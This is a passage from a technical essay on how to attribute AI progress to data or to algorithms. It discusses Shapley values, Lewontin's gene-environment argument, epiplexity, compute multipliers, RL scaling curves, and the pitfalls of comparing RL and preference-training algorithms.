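This matters for the dispute over RLVR. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Millidge partly credits better base models for RL's success. Suppose a gain required better pretraining text, a set of checkable problems and the RL method. Listing the three separately and adding up the two kinds of data gives data two thirds of the credit. Merging the two kinds before the calculation gives data half. Treating the pretrained model as background also gives data half, but all of that half goes to the problems.

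Guillermo Owen extended the Shapley value in 1977 to players who belong to groups, and Audoly and colleagues recommend his version for inputs that change together. His version divides the gain among the groups first and then within each group. If the loss function and the verifier form one group and the problems form another, the problems receive half the gain and the other two receive a quarter each. Splitting a group into finer parts no longer changes the group's total.

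The choice of groups still matters. Moving the verifier into the problems' group gives the loss function a half and the problems and the verifier a quarter each, which halves the problems' share even though only the verifier moved. Anyone who uses Shapley values for attribution should therefore state the groups in advance, and ideally repeat the calculation with the verifier in the other group.

### Interactions that disappear on another scale

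Some interactions exist only because of the unit. Take a second invented laboratory with these scores:

| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 10 | 20 |
| New method | 30 | 60 |

The new data add 10 points under the old method and 30 under the new one, an interaction of 20 points. In ratios, the new data double the score under either method, and the new method triples it with either dataset. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so on a logarithmic scale the interaction is zero and the order of the changes doesn't affect their shares. Together the changes multiply the score by 6, so the data's share is log 2 / log 6, or 39%, and the method's is log 3 / log 6, or 61%.

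No such change of scale can rescue the main example. Let g be any strictly increasing rescaling, meaning that a higher score always has a higher value of g. For the effects to add up without an interaction, the new data would have to make the same difference under both methods:

g(50) − g(24) = g(20) − g(20)

The right-hand side is zero for any g. The left-hand side is positive, because 50 is more than 24 and g is strictly increasing. So no rescaling removes the interaction. The same reasoning applies when a dataset lowers the score under one method and raises it under another.

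The proof works only if the new data have zero or negative effect under the old method. If the score with the old method and the new data were 21, a suitable rescaling would exist. It could convert scores of 20, 21, 24 and 50 to 0, 1, 2 and 3. The new data would then add one unit under either method, and the new method would add two units with either dataset. But this scale treats an improvement from 20 to 21 as equal to one from 24 to 50, and it is hard to think of a use for which that would be true.

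The trick works for any 2×2 table in which each change helps regardless of the other. One can assign values to the lowest score and the two middle ones, keeping their order, and then choose the highest value so that the highest and lowest add up to the same total as the middle two. Several scales remove the interaction this way, and they give different shares. In the modified example, assigning 0, 1, 9 and 10 to the four scores also removes the interaction but raises the method's share from 67% to 90%. Even for the second laboratory, the logarithm is only one of many scales that make the effects additive.

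Removing an interaction is a poor reason to choose a scale. There should be a separate reason to care about ratios, such as that the score measures work done per hour. Testing more than two versions of the data and the method would also help, since a single scale would then have to fit every combination.

### Genes, environments and joint causes

Biologists had a similar argument decades earlier about how much of a trait comes from genes and how much from the environment. The geneticist Richard Lewontin used the example of two men building a wall in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, reprinted from 1974). If both men lay bricks, one can measure their contributions by counting the bricks. But if one man only prepares mortar while his partner does all the bricklaying, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be an absurd way to divide the credit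 for the wall. Lewontin thought it even more absurd to divide a person's height into inches due to genes and inches due to the environment. When causes interact, he wrote, it is "conceptually impossible to assign quantitative values" to them for an individual event.

In *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988), the philosopher Elliott Sober contrasted the effects of genes and environment on height with forces in physics. If gravity and an electrical field both act on a particle, each exerts a force measured in the same unit, and the two forces add up to the total. There are no comparable laws for dividing a person's height between genes and environment, or a model's test score between RL environments and loss functions.

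A common way around the difficulty is to study differences across a population. The analysis of variance divides the variation in a trait into parts associated with genes, with the environment, and with the interaction between them. In AI, someone could collect many models and ask how much of the variation in their scores is associated with the method and how much with the data. Lewontin objected that the answer depends on the mix of cases in the population as well as on how the causes work.

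Suppose each laboratory in a population has one of the four scores from the main example, and laboratories with the new method are no more or less likely to have the new data than those without it. The table shows how the variance divides in three such populations.

| Laboratories with the new method | Laboratories with the new data | Method | Data | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 46% | 27% | 27% |
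| 80% | 50% | 25% | 60% | 15% |
| 50% | 80% | 74% | 13% | 13% |

RLVR and the environments have the same effects in every row, but as RLVR spreads, fewer laboratories differ in their method, so the data appear more important. A survey of recent models could therefore credit data with most of the variation only because nearly everyone had already adopted RLVR. Real surveys are also harder to interpret because laboratories with RLVR have more reason to buy environments. Lewontin noted a similar problem in genetics, where people with different genes may end up in different environments.

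He also warned against assuming that variation will fall if one of its sources disappears. In the first population, the variance of the scores is 156.75. If every laboratory adopts RLVR, half of them score 24 and half score 50, and the variance rises to 169. The laboratories no longer differ in method, but differences in their data now have their full effect because every laboratory uses the method that can use the data.

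Lewontin was concerned that people used heritability, the genetic share of the variance, to judge whether changing the environment would help. A trait can have a heritability of 100% in one population and still respond completely to a simple environmental change, as some inherited metabolic disorders do. Similarly, even if data explain most of the differences among today's AI models, a new algorithm could still produce a large improvement.

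Instead of variances, he wanted researchers to measure what he called the norm of reaction, a table of the outcome for each combination of genotype and environment. The four scores in the main example are a small norm of reaction for a training pipeline. He accepted that dividing up the variance shows how the causes work in the special case where their effects are additive. Whether AI training is close to additive is an empirical question. Patel and Han, in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, found near-additivity when they combined model recipes with text collections from different years of pretraining.

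In *Supplementary Electronic Materials for Heritability and Heterogeneity*, Taylor (2006) thinks that Lewontin's examples blur the difference between an effect and a measurable factor, and so obscure how hard it is to identify the genetic or environmental factors behind an observed difference between plant varieties. A table of training runs has the same limitation. It can show that a collection of environments adds 26 points under RLVR, but not whether the gain came from their difficulty, their variety or the accuracy of their checks.

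### How the value of data depends on the learner

In the main example, the environments add 0 points under imitation and 26 under RLVR. The commenter on Byrnes's essay took this kind of dependence as a reason to favour the algorithm. Two pieces of theory explain more precisely how the same data can help one learner more than another.

Standard information theory doesn't account for this, because it assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an enemy. By the standard measure, the messages contain a lot of information about the enemy's plans because unlimited computation could break the code, even though someone who can't break it learns nothing from them.

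Their alternative restricts the reader to a set V of prediction rules. Let Y be the thing to predict and X the available evidence. The remaining uncertainty about Y is the lowest average surprise that any rule in V can achieve, where the surprise at an outcome is −log of the probability that the rule gave it. Usable information is the reduction in this uncertainty when the reader also sees X:

I(X → Y) = H(Y without X) − H(Y given X)

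Suppose an attack is equally likely to come at dawn or at dusk, and an encrypted message gives the time. Without the message, the uncertainty is one bit. Someone who can't decrypt the message can still only guess, so it gives them zero usable information. Once decrypted, it gives them one bit. Computation can therefore create usable information, although it can't increase information as Shannon measures it. The two measures are equal if V contains every possible rule.

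*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea from a single prediction to whole datasets. It considers every program that can model a dataset within a time limit T, and chooses the one that minimises the program's length plus the expected number of bits needed to encode the data with it. The length of that program is the dataset's epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with that much computing power can extract. The expected number of bits needed to encode the data measures how much still looks random to that learner.

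To test the measure, Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict simple grid simulations, in which each cell changes based on its own state and its two neighbours' states. The programs that generated the data differed almost only in the rule. Under rule 15 the model quickly learned everything, and under rule 30 it made no progress because the output looked random. Under rule 54 it kept improving with more computing power, so only that dataset had high epiplexity.

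An experiment with chess is closer to a training decision. Finzi and colleagues trained models on records of games in two formats, one with the moves before the final position and the other with the moves after it. Working out the moves from the position is harder than working out the position from the moves, and the measured epiplexity was higher for the format that put the position first. Models trained on that format did about as well on chess puzzles as models trained on the other, and clearly better at judging which side was ahead. With little computing power, the difference in epiplexity disappeared. The games were the same throughout, so their value as training data depended on their format and on the learner's computing power.

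Finzi and colleagues mention the option of also limiting the learner to models that a particular training procedure can reach with a particular architecture. The information in a dataset would then depend on the training algorithm by definition. The value can also change during a training run. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) uses the model's current loss, instead of its final loss, to estimate the gain and choose the data that would add the most structure at each stage.

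This theory supports the claim that data have no value independent of a learner. It doesn't give a number for an RL environment, because both measures concern predicting given data, whereas in RLVR the model writes its own attempts and receives rewards. Finzi and colleagues also stress that epiplexity measures how much structure a model learns, which may be irrelevant to any particular task.

It also doesn't favour the algorithm in the dispute over credit, since in the example RLVR adds 4 points with the textbook problems and 30 with the environments. Computation is another candidate for credit. Finzi and colleagues argue that it can create information for a learner with limited computing power, and they use AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also learned chess, as an example. AlphaZero used no human games, and the game rules and training algorithm both have short descriptions, yet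 the trained network holds megabytes of information about good play. Dividing credit between data and algorithm alone leaves out the contribution of computation.

### Questions that still have answers

We can still say something about the importance of data or algorithms. All four scores in the example are ordinary measurements, and so are the differences between them. The difficulty arises in total attribution, which divides a whole gain among its causes and so needs a rule for sharing any interaction between them. Marginal attribution needs no such rule because it measures only the effect of one change from a stated starting point.

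Northcott, a philosopher who extends Lewontin's critique, likewise proposes measuring a cause's strength through interventions instead of shares of variance. A laboratory that already uses RLVR gains 26 points from the environments, while one that still relies on imitation gains nothing from them. These results are consistent as long as each is stated with its starting point.

Most decisions also require marginal effects. Suppose RLVR costs $1 million to set up and the environments cost $10 million. A laboratory with neither can gain 4 points for $1 million or 30 points for $11 million, and it should never buy the environments alone. The Shapley values, 17 for RLVR and 13 for the environments, don't help it choose. The 13 would also mislead both laboratories in the previous paragraph, because the environments add 26 points for one and nothing for the other.

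Anyone who asks about the historical effect of an invention has to decide whether to include what other people did in response. Suppose RLVR came first and raised the score by 4 points, and the new environments later raised it by another 26. An accurate history would include both figures. But if companies built the environments only because RLVR had created a demand for them, the score would have stayed at 20 without RLVR. The full effect of its invention is then 30 points, 26 of which came through the data.

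Marginal effects have limits too. The 26 points apply to one base model, one test and one amount of computing power. With a weaker base model that failed every task in every environment, the environments might add nothing under RLVR either. Forecasters and funders usually want to know what a second collection of environments would add, which can't be calculated from the four scores. Measuring it requires a new experiment that starts from the model with both changes.

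The table matches common questions to the comparison that answers each of them, with the results from the main example.

| Question | Comparison | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What would a laboratory with neither change gain from the method alone? | Old method and old data, against new method and old data | 4 |
| What would that laboratory gain from the data alone? | Old method and old data, against old method and new data | 0 |
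| What are the new data worth to a laboratory that already has the new method? | New method and old data, against both new | 26 |
| What is the new method worth to a laboratory that already has the new data? | Old method and new data, against both new | 30 |
| What did the two changes achieve together? | Both old, against both new | 30 |
| How much of the gain required both changes? | All four combinations | 26 |
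| What did the method's invention cause, including the data that people built in response? | The world as it was, against a world without the invention | 30, if nobody would otherwise have built the data |
| How should two teams divide the credit or a bonus? | Shapley values, with factors and groups chosen in advance | 17 for the method, 13 for the data |
| How much of the variation among laboratories goes with data? | Analysis of variance for a named population | 13% to 60% in the three populations above |
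| What would more data or a better method add next? | New runs that start from both new | Unknown from these four scores |

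## Choosing the unit of measurement

The comparisons so far have all measured gains in test points. A laboratory could also measure them as a fall in prediction error, as computing power saved, or as a change in the shape of a training curve. The choice of unit can change how large an improvement appears, and sometimes which of two recipes appears better.

### Benchmark points

A test point is easy to understand, but it doesn't represent a fixed amount of progress. A model that scores 95% can gain only 5 more points, however good the next improvement. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on chess games and then used RL on chess puzzles. The stronger models already scored close to the maximum on the easy puzzles, which made their rates of improvement look too low. The researchers therefore compared those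 rates on puzzles of intermediate difficulty.

A logarithmic scale gives equal weight to equal proportional gains, but the attribution can then depend heavily on a difference of less than one point in the starting score. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses −log of the success rate, so a rise from 1% to 2% counts as much as one from 40% to 80%. In DAPO, plain GRPO took a base model from near 0% to 30%, and five further changes took it to 50%. Measured in percentage points, the five changes account for about 40% of the whole gain. On the logarithmic scale, they account for 13% if the base model scored 1%, and 8% if it scored 0.1%.

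A score also depends on the number of attempts. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang et al., 2026) found that RL often raised pass@1 while lowering pass@1024.

### Loss on held-out text

Pretraining researchers usually prefer to measure loss, which is how badly the model predicts each token, on average, in text it wasn't trained on. Loss falls smoothly as training continues, so it can show improvements too small to change a test score.

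Loss is a poor unit for comparing datasets because its value depends on the text used to measure it. If one model trained on web pages and another on textbooks, each will have an advantage on text like its own training data. Loss per token also changes with the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran no experiments on datasets in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, and they give the dependence on test text as one reason.

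Loss on ordinary text also doesn't measure most of what RLVR changes, because a model can learn to give correct answers more often without getting better at predicting web pages. Loss is more useful as a measure of the model before RL. In the chess experiments, models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after RL, and loss predicted those scores more closely than it predicted the scores before RL.

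### Compute multipliers

A compute multiplier expresses an improvement in terms of compute. If an old method needs 8 units of compute to reach some level of performance and a new one needs 2, the multiplier is 4. Researchers can use it to compare a new architecture, a better dataset and a faster chip on the same scale.

The answer may differ at another level of performance, so Gundlach and colleagues define a function f such that the old method with compute C performs as well as the new method with compute C/f(C). A single number is enough only if f is constant. In that case, on a graph of performance against the logarithm of compute, the new method shifts the whole curve sideways without changing its shape.

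They tested this on small language models, measuring compute in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. In one set of ablations, they swapped one component at a time in a modern 3.6-million-parameter Transformer for its older version. The largest multiplier, 1.87×, came from moving a step that rescales the network's internal signals. A better rule for updating parameters gave 1.67×, a newer way of encoding word order 1.44×, and a newer activation function 1.17×.

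Such gains don't always multiply, though forecasters often assume they do. When the researchers restored four older components together, the measured loss was 1.33×, while multiplying the separate estimates implied 3.55×. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the older design that Transformers replaced, and measured a gain of 7.9×, while multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7×. They attribute these gaps to old components doing worse in a modern system than in their original one, as a Model T engine would in a modern car. The removal test in the RLVR example also overcounted, with separate losses that added up to 56 points when the whole gain was 30.

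### A multiplier that grows with compute

The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM also grew with scale, from 6.3× at 10^15 FLOP to 26× at 3 × 10^16 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's description of the first version of the study.

The multiplier grows because the two curves have different slopes. In the revised study, the part of the loss that training can remove falls roughly as C^−0.093 for the Transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The multiplier is the LSTM's compute divided by the Transformer's, so it grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4 times for every tenfold increase in C.

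The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM comes partly from an interaction between architecture and compute. Someone with a small budget who switches to the Transformer gets a small multiplier, and someone who spends more on LSTMs gets none. Crediting a large multiplier entirely to algorithms ignores the spending that was also needed to produce it.

The first version's curves, extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP, gave a total gain of over 20,000×. The LSTM runs had stopped below 10^17 FLOP, and Epoch AI's Anson Ho objected to extending the result across five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues have since lowered their estimate of the total for 2012 to 2023, to 6,930× in a conference abstract and to 3,360×, at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, in their revised text. Going by the fitted slopes, the smaller compute budget accounts for only a factor of about 2.2. The revised figure is also very sensitive to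 the gap between the slopes. Changing that gap by 25% in either direction, while holding the loss measured at 10^16 FLOP fixed, gives totals ranging from 485× to 35,860×. The claim that the advantage grows with scale is much better supported than any of these totals, because the growth appears within the range that the researchers tested.

The choice of reference model matters just as much. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last, that all use the same design, which is always twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer. If the reference is an ordinary Transformer, the efficiency multiplier stays at 2×, so the rate of progress is zero. If the reference is an LSTM, the multiplier grows by about 63% a year, even though the design never changes.

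None of these figures includes RL, which the researchers treat as outside their scope. They do cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that the move to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Such a multiplier doesn't account for how much more compute reasoning models use each time they answer.

### The reinforcement learning curve

For RL, the most thorough attempt to go beyond a single score is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters and a pool of about 53,000 mathematics problems. They held out 1,000 of those problems, had the model attempt each one 16 times after every 100 training steps, and fitted this curve to the average success rate:

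R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

- **R(C)** is the success rate after RL compute C.
- **R0** is the success rate at the start.
- **A** is the asymptote, the success rate that the curve approaches as compute grows.
- **Cmid** is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, A − R0.
- **B** sets how steeply the curve rises around that midpoint.

Together, Cmid and B describe efficiency. Rearranging the equation shows that the model reaches a fraction q of its possible gain at C = Cmid × (q/(1 − q))^(1/B). For the researchers' preferred recipe, ScaleRL, Cmid was 2,542 GPU-hours and B was 1.92, so the curve reaches 90% of the gain after about 8,000 GPU-hours. With the same Cmid but B = 1, reaching 90% would take almost 23,000 GPU-hours.

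Separating the asymptote from efficiency matters because one recipe can be ahead early and behind later. Take two invented recipes that both start at R0 = 0.2 with B = 1. Recipe X has A = 0.6 and Cmid = 1,000, and recipe Y has A = 0.5 and Cmid = 250. Y leads 0.35 to 0.28 at C = 250, but X leads 0.52 to 0.48 at C = 4,000. If the recipes differ only in their training problems, a researcher who stops at C = 250 will conclude that X's problems are 7 points worse, while one who stops at C = 4,000 will conclude that they are 4 points better.

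The next table gives the compute that each recipe needs to reach a given score. The multiplier is Y's compute divided by X's.

| Score | X needs | Y needs | Multiplier for X over Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 600 | 250 | 0.42 |
| 0.467 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1 |
| 0.49 | 2,636 | 7,250 | 2.75 |
| 0.499 | 2,960 | 74,750 | 25 |
| 0.52 | 4,000 | Never reaches it | None |

Someone free to choose the score could get almost any multiplier here. At a score of 0.52 there is no multiplier, because no amount of compute takes Y past 0.5. Calling the multiplier infinite wouldn't help, since it would be infinite whether X's asymptote were 0.53 or 0.9. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their function may be undefined where a method plateaus. That is an edge case for pretraining, but it could easily be the main case for RL.

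### What moved the asymptote

Khatri and colleagues first changed one choice at a time in a basic recipe similar to GRPO, in runs of roughly 4,000 GPU-hours. They then combined the best options into ScaleRL and reversed one choice at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Three repeats of ScaleRL suggested an error margin of about 0.02 on the asymptote.

| Choice | Added to the basic recipe | Reversed in ScaleRL |
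|---|---|---|
| A different loss function (CISPO instead of DAPO's) | Much higher asymptote | Similar asymptote, lower efficiency |
| More precise arithmetic in the final layer | Asymptote rose from 0.52 to 0.61 | Little difference |
| Leaving out all-right and all-wrong groups | Higher asymptote | Asymptote within the error margin |
| Updating the model while rollouts are still being generated | Similar asymptote, much higher efficiency | Asymptote within the error margin |
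| Rescaling advantages across the batch | Similar performance | Asymptote within the error margin |

The arithmetic fix shows how much a result can depend on the starting recipe. Khatri and colleagues used separate software to generate rollouts and to train on them, and the two computed slightly different probabilities for the same token. Higher precision reduced the mismatch. This raised the asymptote by 9 points in the basic recipe but by almost nothing in ScaleRL, probably because the new loss function is less sensitive to such errors. If so, the fix and the loss function interact negatively. Few people would classify numerical precision as either data or algorithm, yet in the basic recipe it produced a larger gain than those reported for many published algorithms.

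Other changes raised the asymptote even in ScaleRL. Allowing rollouts of about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 raised it from 0.610 to 0.645, and increasing the batch size from 512 to 2,048 raised it from 0.605 to 0.645. Cmid roughly quadrupled in both cases, so both changes are real examples of recipe X, which is slower at first but better later. A much larger model, Llama-4 Scout, reached an asymptote of 0.710.

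The study is inconsistent about some choices. Its abstract lists the timing of updates among those that mainly affect efficiency, but an appendix describes it as one of the few that shift the asymptote. The abstract also lists the choice of which problems to repeat as mainly affecting efficiency, but in the basic recipe the asymptote rose when the researchers dropped problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time.

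### Does the data set the ceiling?

Attribution would be much easier if data alone determined how good a model can get and the algorithm determined only how fast it gets there. One could then read the data's contribution from A and the algorithm's from B and Cmid. Li and colleagues make this division in the heading of their discussion of scaling, "Asymptotes on the Data Substrate, Efficiency on the Optimiser", but in the table beneath it they allow the loss function a secondary effect on the ceiling.

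It doesn't fit Khatri and colleagues' results. Their equation applies to a fixed model and fixed training data, and almost all their runs drew on the same pool of problems, yet the asymptote changed with the loss function, numerical precision, batch size and rollout length. Changing only the limit in DAPO's loss function on how far a token's probability can rise in one update also changed the asymptote. In one of the few runs with a different pool, the researchers added coding problems to the mathematics problems, and the asymptote for mathematics was 0.595 instead of 0.610, a difference within the error margin.

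These experiments hardly varied the data, so they can't show that data don't affect the ceiling. He et al. did vary the data, comparing two GRPO runs with the same model, number of tokens and compute. The runs divided the budget differently among tasks, environments and repeated attempts, and used different types of reward. Their success rates differed by 14 percentage points. But this gap is at one level of compute, and as recipes X and Y show, it could come from a difference in the ceiling or in how fast the runs approach it.

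Shen and colleagues have better evidence that data can affect the asymptote, though it concerns pretraining data. They fitted the same type of curve to RL runs that started from different checkpoints of a 20-million-parameter chess model. Pretraining loss predicted the fitted asymptotes, much as it had predicted the scores after RL. The better checkpoints were trained on more games, and therefore with more compute.

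The same study found that models pretrained on more tokens gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. A higher asymptote (A) could explain this without a separate effect of data on speed. At its midpoint, the RL curve rises by (A − R0) × B/4 for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute, so a higher A makes the curve steeper even if B stays the same.

A weaker version of the summary still holds. Once Khatri and colleagues had a stable recipe, reversing any one of the algorithmic choices they tested mostly changed the recipe's speed. This is useful to a laboratory that already has a good recipe, but it is weak evidence about how much algorithms have contributed historically, because that history includes getting from an unstable recipe to a stable one.

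### How far to trust a fitted asymptote

Researchers estimate an asymptote by extending a fitted curve beyond the last measurement, so the estimate depends on which curve they choose. Khatri and colleagues fitted two kinds of curve to the first half of their longest run. A power law gave an asymptote of 1.0 when the fit started at 1,500 GPU-hours and 0.74 when it started at 5,000. The S-shaped curve above gave 0.645 from both starting points, and the run did level off near that value.

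That is a good reason to prefer their curve for that run, but it won't always be possible to tell which curve to prefer. Cheng and colleagues derive both an S-shaped curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute as approximations to the same model of RL training. The straight line has no asymptote. In their tests, how reliably fitted curves predicted later training varied with the mix of training problems and the test domain. Khatri and colleagues' successful forecasts mostly covered a doubling of compute. Shen and colleagues decided that most of their runs were too short to identify a ceiling, so they fitted straight lines instead.

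The unit of compute also affects measured efficiency. Khatri and colleagues counted GPU-hours, so a change that reduced chip idle time appeared as higher efficiency even if it saved no arithmetic. Shen and colleagues counted FLOP to exclude such effects. GPU-hours matter to a laboratory that pays for chips by the hour, but FLOP is the better measure for isolating the effect of the learning algorithm.

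Using these curves to compare two datasets also requires a test that is independent of both datasets. Khatri and colleagues drew their test problems from the same pool as their training problems, which works well for comparing algorithms trained on that pool. But if a second laboratory trained on a different pool and tested on problems held out from it, its asymptote could be higher because its test problems were easier.

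## Changing the algorithm while the data stay fixed

The most direct way to measure an algorithm's contribution is to train the same base model twice on the same problems and change only the algorithm. In published comparisons of this kind, the scores often differ by a few points. Most of these comparisons test one version of RL or preference training against another, so they don't measure how much a model gains from using RL at all.

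### What to hold fixed

*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning. In rejection sampling, the model attempts each problem many times, a verifier picks out the correct attempts, and ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to imitate them. Both methods need problems and a verifier but no human-written solutions, so they can use exactly the same data.

The imitation runs and GRPO both started from Qwen3-4B-Base and used the same 100 problems, verifier and limit on rollout length. In each problem, the model had to filter and transform a range of whole numbers and then report, for example, the median of what remained. Each method used 19,200 rollouts. The imitation runs drew all of theirs from the base model at the start, while GRPO generated 64 from the current model at each of 300 steps. The text of the rollouts therefore differed, as it does in any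 comparison of algorithms.

No comparison can match every quantity, and Chaudhry chose to match rollouts, which is sensible because they usually take the most compute. On a mix of easy and hard problems, the imitation runs updated the model about 2,000 times, while GRPO updated it 300 times.

Each algorithm should also get the same amount of tuning. Chaudhry deliberately tuned them unequally, trying nine combinations of learning rate and training length for imitation on each set of problems and none for GRPO, whose settings came mostly from an earlier paper. GRPO still won, so poor tuning of imitation can't explain the result. If GRPO had lost, the experiment couldn't have shown whether the algorithm or its settings were responsible.

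Chaudhry trained each version three times with different seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in a run. On 300 test problems, models trained on the mixed problems averaged 78.8% with GRPO and 69.6% with imitation. Models trained on the easy problems averaged 74.3% with GRPO and 65.9% with imitation. The base model had scored 67.3%, so imitation hardly helped.

Chaudhry added those two comparisons after seeing the test results. The comparison planned in advance used 73 problems that the base model solved on some but not all of eight attempts. GRPO led by 10.9 points on these, though it had 37% more rollouts. The evidence is good for this artificial task and base model, but we would need similar experiments on other tasks and models to know how far it extends.

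### Settings and hidden details

Before anyone used RL on language models at scale, researchers had learned how much tuning and implementation details matter. PPO had replaced the older Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), and people usually credited the improvement to PPO's clipping rule. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) reported that the standard PPO implementation also contained nine other changes that TRPO implementations lacked, such as rescaling the rewards and gradually lowering the learning rate. The study compared both algorithms, with and without such details, on training simulated robots to walk, and averaged the total reward over at least 80 training runs per estimate.

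| Robot | TRPO | TRPO with the details | PPO without the details | PPO with the details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,043 | 2,466 | 2,142 | 2,513 |
| Walker2d | 2,791 | 3,050 | 2,735 | 3,292 |
| Humanoid | 586 | 1,030 | 674 | 806 |

The usual comparison was between TRPO without the implementation details and PPO with them, and it puts PPO 470 points ahead on Hopper. Switching only the core algorithm from TRPO to PPO adds 99 points without the details and 47 with them, while the details add about 400 to either algorithm. On Humanoid, PPO scores 88 points higher than TRPO when neither has the details and 224 lower when both do.

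The details are also part of the algorithm because they change how the robot learns, so this finding is no reason to give data more credit. It does mean an algorithm's name can poorly describe what a researcher changed.

Training settings can have large effects even when the algorithm stays the same. *LLMZERO* (Fang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model reads the training curves, proposes new settings and resumes training from a saved checkpoint. On multiple-choice questions about music theory, Qwen3-0.6B scored 30.5% before RL, 44.0% after GRPO with default settings, and 61.5% after the system searched for better settings.

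All those RL runs used GRPO and the same training questions. The search changed the learning rate, the penalty for drifting from the reference model, the sampling temperature, the clipping limits, the batch size, the number of rollouts, the length limit and the number of passes through the data. The 17.5-point gain therefore came from tuning, and part of it probably came from added compute, since more rollouts, longer answers and extra passes all use more compute. Fang and colleagues also kept the try with the best validation score out of 16.

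The size of the gain is uncertain too. With 200 test questions, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. When a weaker language model proposed the changes, the search ended at 39.5%, below the default. In larger experiments with Qwen3-4B, the full system beat a standard GRPO recipe by 16 points on music theory but by 4 to 8 points on three other tasks. Eight runs with randomly chosen settings achieved about half of the gain on music theory. Those runs made three to five passes through the data while the standard recipe made one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the settings.

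A researcher who tunes a new algorithm but runs the old one with default settings could easily produce a lead of several points even if the new algorithm is no better. Using identical settings doesn't solve this, because a learning rate that suits one algorithm may be wrong for the other. The fair approach is to give each algorithm the same number of trial runs, choose its best settings on a validation set, and compare the two on a separate test set.

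### Gains that shrink under a standard test

A comparison can also go wrong during evaluation. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine published models 20 times each and found that scores varied by 5 to 15 percentage points with the seed used for sampling answers. The variation was largest on AIME 2024 and another small mathematics exam. They also found that running the same model on different computer clusters changed its AIME score by up to 8 points, and they recommend averaging at least ten runs on such small tests.

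They then re-evaluated many published models with the same software and hardware, tuning the sampling settings for each. Several developers had applied RL to R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's answers. The table gives average scores over ten runs.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B, before further RL | 28.7 | 22.3 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 |
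| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 24.0 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 |

The gains of 10 to 15% that the Open-RS developers had reported disappeared in the new evaluation. Hochlehnert and colleagues found clear improvements across benchmarks only for DeepScaleR. They suspected that developers had fitted their recipes to the 2024 exam, because gains were larger on it than on the 2025 exam.

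They are somewhat too harsh on the intermediate cases. One of their main charts compares the RL models' average scores with the spread of single runs of the original model, but an average of ten runs varies much less than one run. The original model's scores on AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of 4.8 points, so the average of ten runs has a standard error of about 1.5 points. FastCuRL's lead of 7.6 points is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in sampling answers, although it may not hold on other problems.

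Repeating the evaluation does not measure how much models vary between training runs. If a developer trains one model with each algorithm and tests both a hundred times, the scores will be precise, but a second training run with the same algorithm might have produced a noticeably better or worse model. Comparing algorithms therefore requires several training runs with each one, as well as several evaluations.

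### Twenty versions of one loss function

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Xiaoyi Li, 2026) addressed several of these problems by putting many algorithms into one program with the same model loading, optimizer and evaluation. The study covers eight algorithms, four sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct and about 240 training runs.

In 100 of those runs, Li trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, using 20 versions of the Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) loss function with five seeds each. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers, making the better answer more probable relative to the worse one, without new rollouts during training. The original DPO averaged 49.8%. After correction for 19 comparisons, no other version was significantly better, and only SimPO was significantly worse, at 38.2%.

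Li ranks four choices by their effect on GSM8K scores: about 50 points for model size, 10 for the broad type of training, 9 for learning from fresh rollouts instead of fixed examples, and 1 for the loss function.

The last figure is less certain than it looks. The two best versions of DPO beat the original by 4.1 and 3.9 points, which would have counted as significant without the correction. Li estimates that five seeds were enough to detect a difference of 1 point. But with a standard deviation of 2 points, which is typical of these runs, a standard calculation shows that the corrected test would reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more. The results are good evidence that none of the 19 alternatives was far better than DPO, but only weak evidence that the differences are as small as 1 point.

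The program also didn't pass the seed to the component that shuffles the data, so many runs with different seeds processed the same examples in the same order. For 12 of the 20 versions, the final training loss was identical across all five seeds. Li fixed this and retrained five of the main methods at this size, with three seeds each, and their ranking didn't change.

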